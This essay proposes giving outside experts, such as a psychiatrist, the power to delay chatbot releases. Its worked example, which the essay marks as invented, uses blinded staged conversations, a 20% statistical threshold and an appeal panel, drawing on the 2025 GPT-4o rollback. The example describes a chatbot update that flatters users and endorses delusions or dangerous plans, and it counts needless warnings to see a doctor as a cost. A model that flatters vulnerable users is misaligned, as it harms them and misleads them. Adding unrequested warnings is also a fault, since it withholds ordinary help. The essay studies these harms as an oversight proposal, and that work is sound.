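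AI companies have given some outsiders much better terms than OpenAI is publicly known to have given its wellbeing council. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

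All four specialise in AI rather than in medicine or teaching. A company could offer the same terms to a team of psychiatrists, who would then see test results before a launch and could tell the public if the company ignored them. To protect the first users, the psychiatrists would also need the power to delay the launch, because publishing would not let them stop it and a report that appeared a month later would come too late.

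### How a power to delay could work

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot update on a Thursday, similar to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users like it and return more often, but some testers think it flatters people. The company has given a psychiatrist the power to delay a release by up to ten working days. The details below are invented but draw on the arrangements already described.

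Months earlier, the psychiatrist and the company agreed on a charter specifying the evidence she will see. Each of the two versions goes through 500 staged conversations, in which the user might describe a delusion, say he has stopped taking his medication or propose a reckless plan. Clinicians who don't know which version they are reading count the replies that endorse the belief or the plan. Four clinicians could read all 1,000 conversations in about a day, at two minutes each. If two testers independently record the same concern, the company must add conversations that test for it.

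The charter also sets the threshold for delaying the release. The psychiatrist may delay it if harmful replies increase and chance would produce a difference that large less than 20% of the time. The usual cutoff is 5%, but a short delay needs less proof than a claim of benefit.

| Evidence | Current version | New version | What the charter says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that endorse a delusion or dangerous plan | 40 of 500 | 55 of 500 | Can justify a delay |
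| Needless advice to see a doctor, in 500 ordinary conversations | 60 | 50 | The reviewer must consider it |
| Testers who recorded that the model flatters users | None | 3 of 12 | Requires extra conversations |
| Users who return the next day | 50% | 50.5% | The reviewer sees it, but it can't cancel a delay |

Chance alone would produce a difference as large as 40 against 55 about 11% of the time. This evidence falls short of the usual standard but meets the charter's, so the psychiatrist delays the release. She writes a page with the figures, three of the worst replies and what would change her mind. She also notes that the new version gives fewer needless warnings, an improvement the company should try to keep.

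During the delay, the company runs another 1,500 conversations with each version. The current version gives 120 harmful replies and the new one gives 165. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time. Under the charter, if that probability is below 5% at this stage, the company must fix the update before releasing it. Otherwise, the delay would have ended automatically.

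The product manager can appeal to a panel of a clinician from another profession, a statistician and a senior employee who doesn't work on the product. The panel has three working days to decide, and the update stays on hold meanwhile. The chief executive can overrule the panel, as a drug company can reject its committee's advice, but must publish the reasons along with the psychiatrist's page.

OpenAI's testers in April 2025 could have used this procedure to turn their impression that the model was "slightly off" into a number, but only if the staged conversations included the sort of flattery they had noticed. A psychiatrist who wrote those conversations with only suicide in mind might have found nothing wrong.

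### Objections to giving experts this power

With the threshold in the example, chance alone would delay about one in ten updates that are no worse than the current version. If a company releases an update every fortnight, that means two or three unnecessary delays a year. A delay can also hurt users when the new model is safer. The charter reduces this danger by comparing each update with the version already in use, and it should exempt urgent fixes and returns to an earlier version. OpenAI needed to withdraw its April update within days, and a reviewer should not have been able to slow that down. In NHS England's focus groups, clinicians and manufacturers wanted to keep mandatory safety standards but apply stricter ones to riskier products. This approach would also spare companies from reviewing trivial changes, such as a new typeface.

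A reviewer may also come to share the company's outlook. She depends on it for her fee and her data, and probably likes the people whose work she would be delaying. Sponsors also pay the members of data monitoring committees, so payment alone needn't disqualify anyone. It would help if a professional body chose the reviewer for a fixed term and the company could not dismiss her for delaying a release. The FDA's advice against appointing people with strong views is harder to follow when the product is a chatbot, because most psychiatrists who know enough to review one have probably formed an opinion. A company could use that advice to exclude critics while appointing enthusiasts, so the professional body should apply it to both.

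Liability is a reason to let the reviewer delay a release without asking her to certify that the model is safe. If she had to approve every release, the company could blame her for a user's death, so she might refuse to approve any model that didn't tell every user to see a doctor. A reviewer who only decides whether the figures have crossed a threshold makes a narrower judgement. A user's family might still sue her for failing to act, so the company would have to cover her legal costs, as sponsors of drug trials commonly do for committee members.

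Deciding whose judgement should set the threshold is harder. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies for Jafari and colleagues could not agree on how clearly a chatbot should state its limits, and a teacher or a specialist in ageing would have different priorities. Williams and colleagues suggest that a clinical constitution should allow a range of defensible approaches above a minimum standard. A charter could do the same by letting experts delay a release only for failures that every relevant profession rejects, such as giving a diet plan to someone with anorexia or agreeing with a user that the neighbours are sending messages through the radio. Other objections would go to the company as published advice.

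That limit would leave out some harms that experts care about. Teachers, parents and examiners disagree about how much help a pupil should get, so a "Show me the answer" button would probably never meet the standard for a delay.
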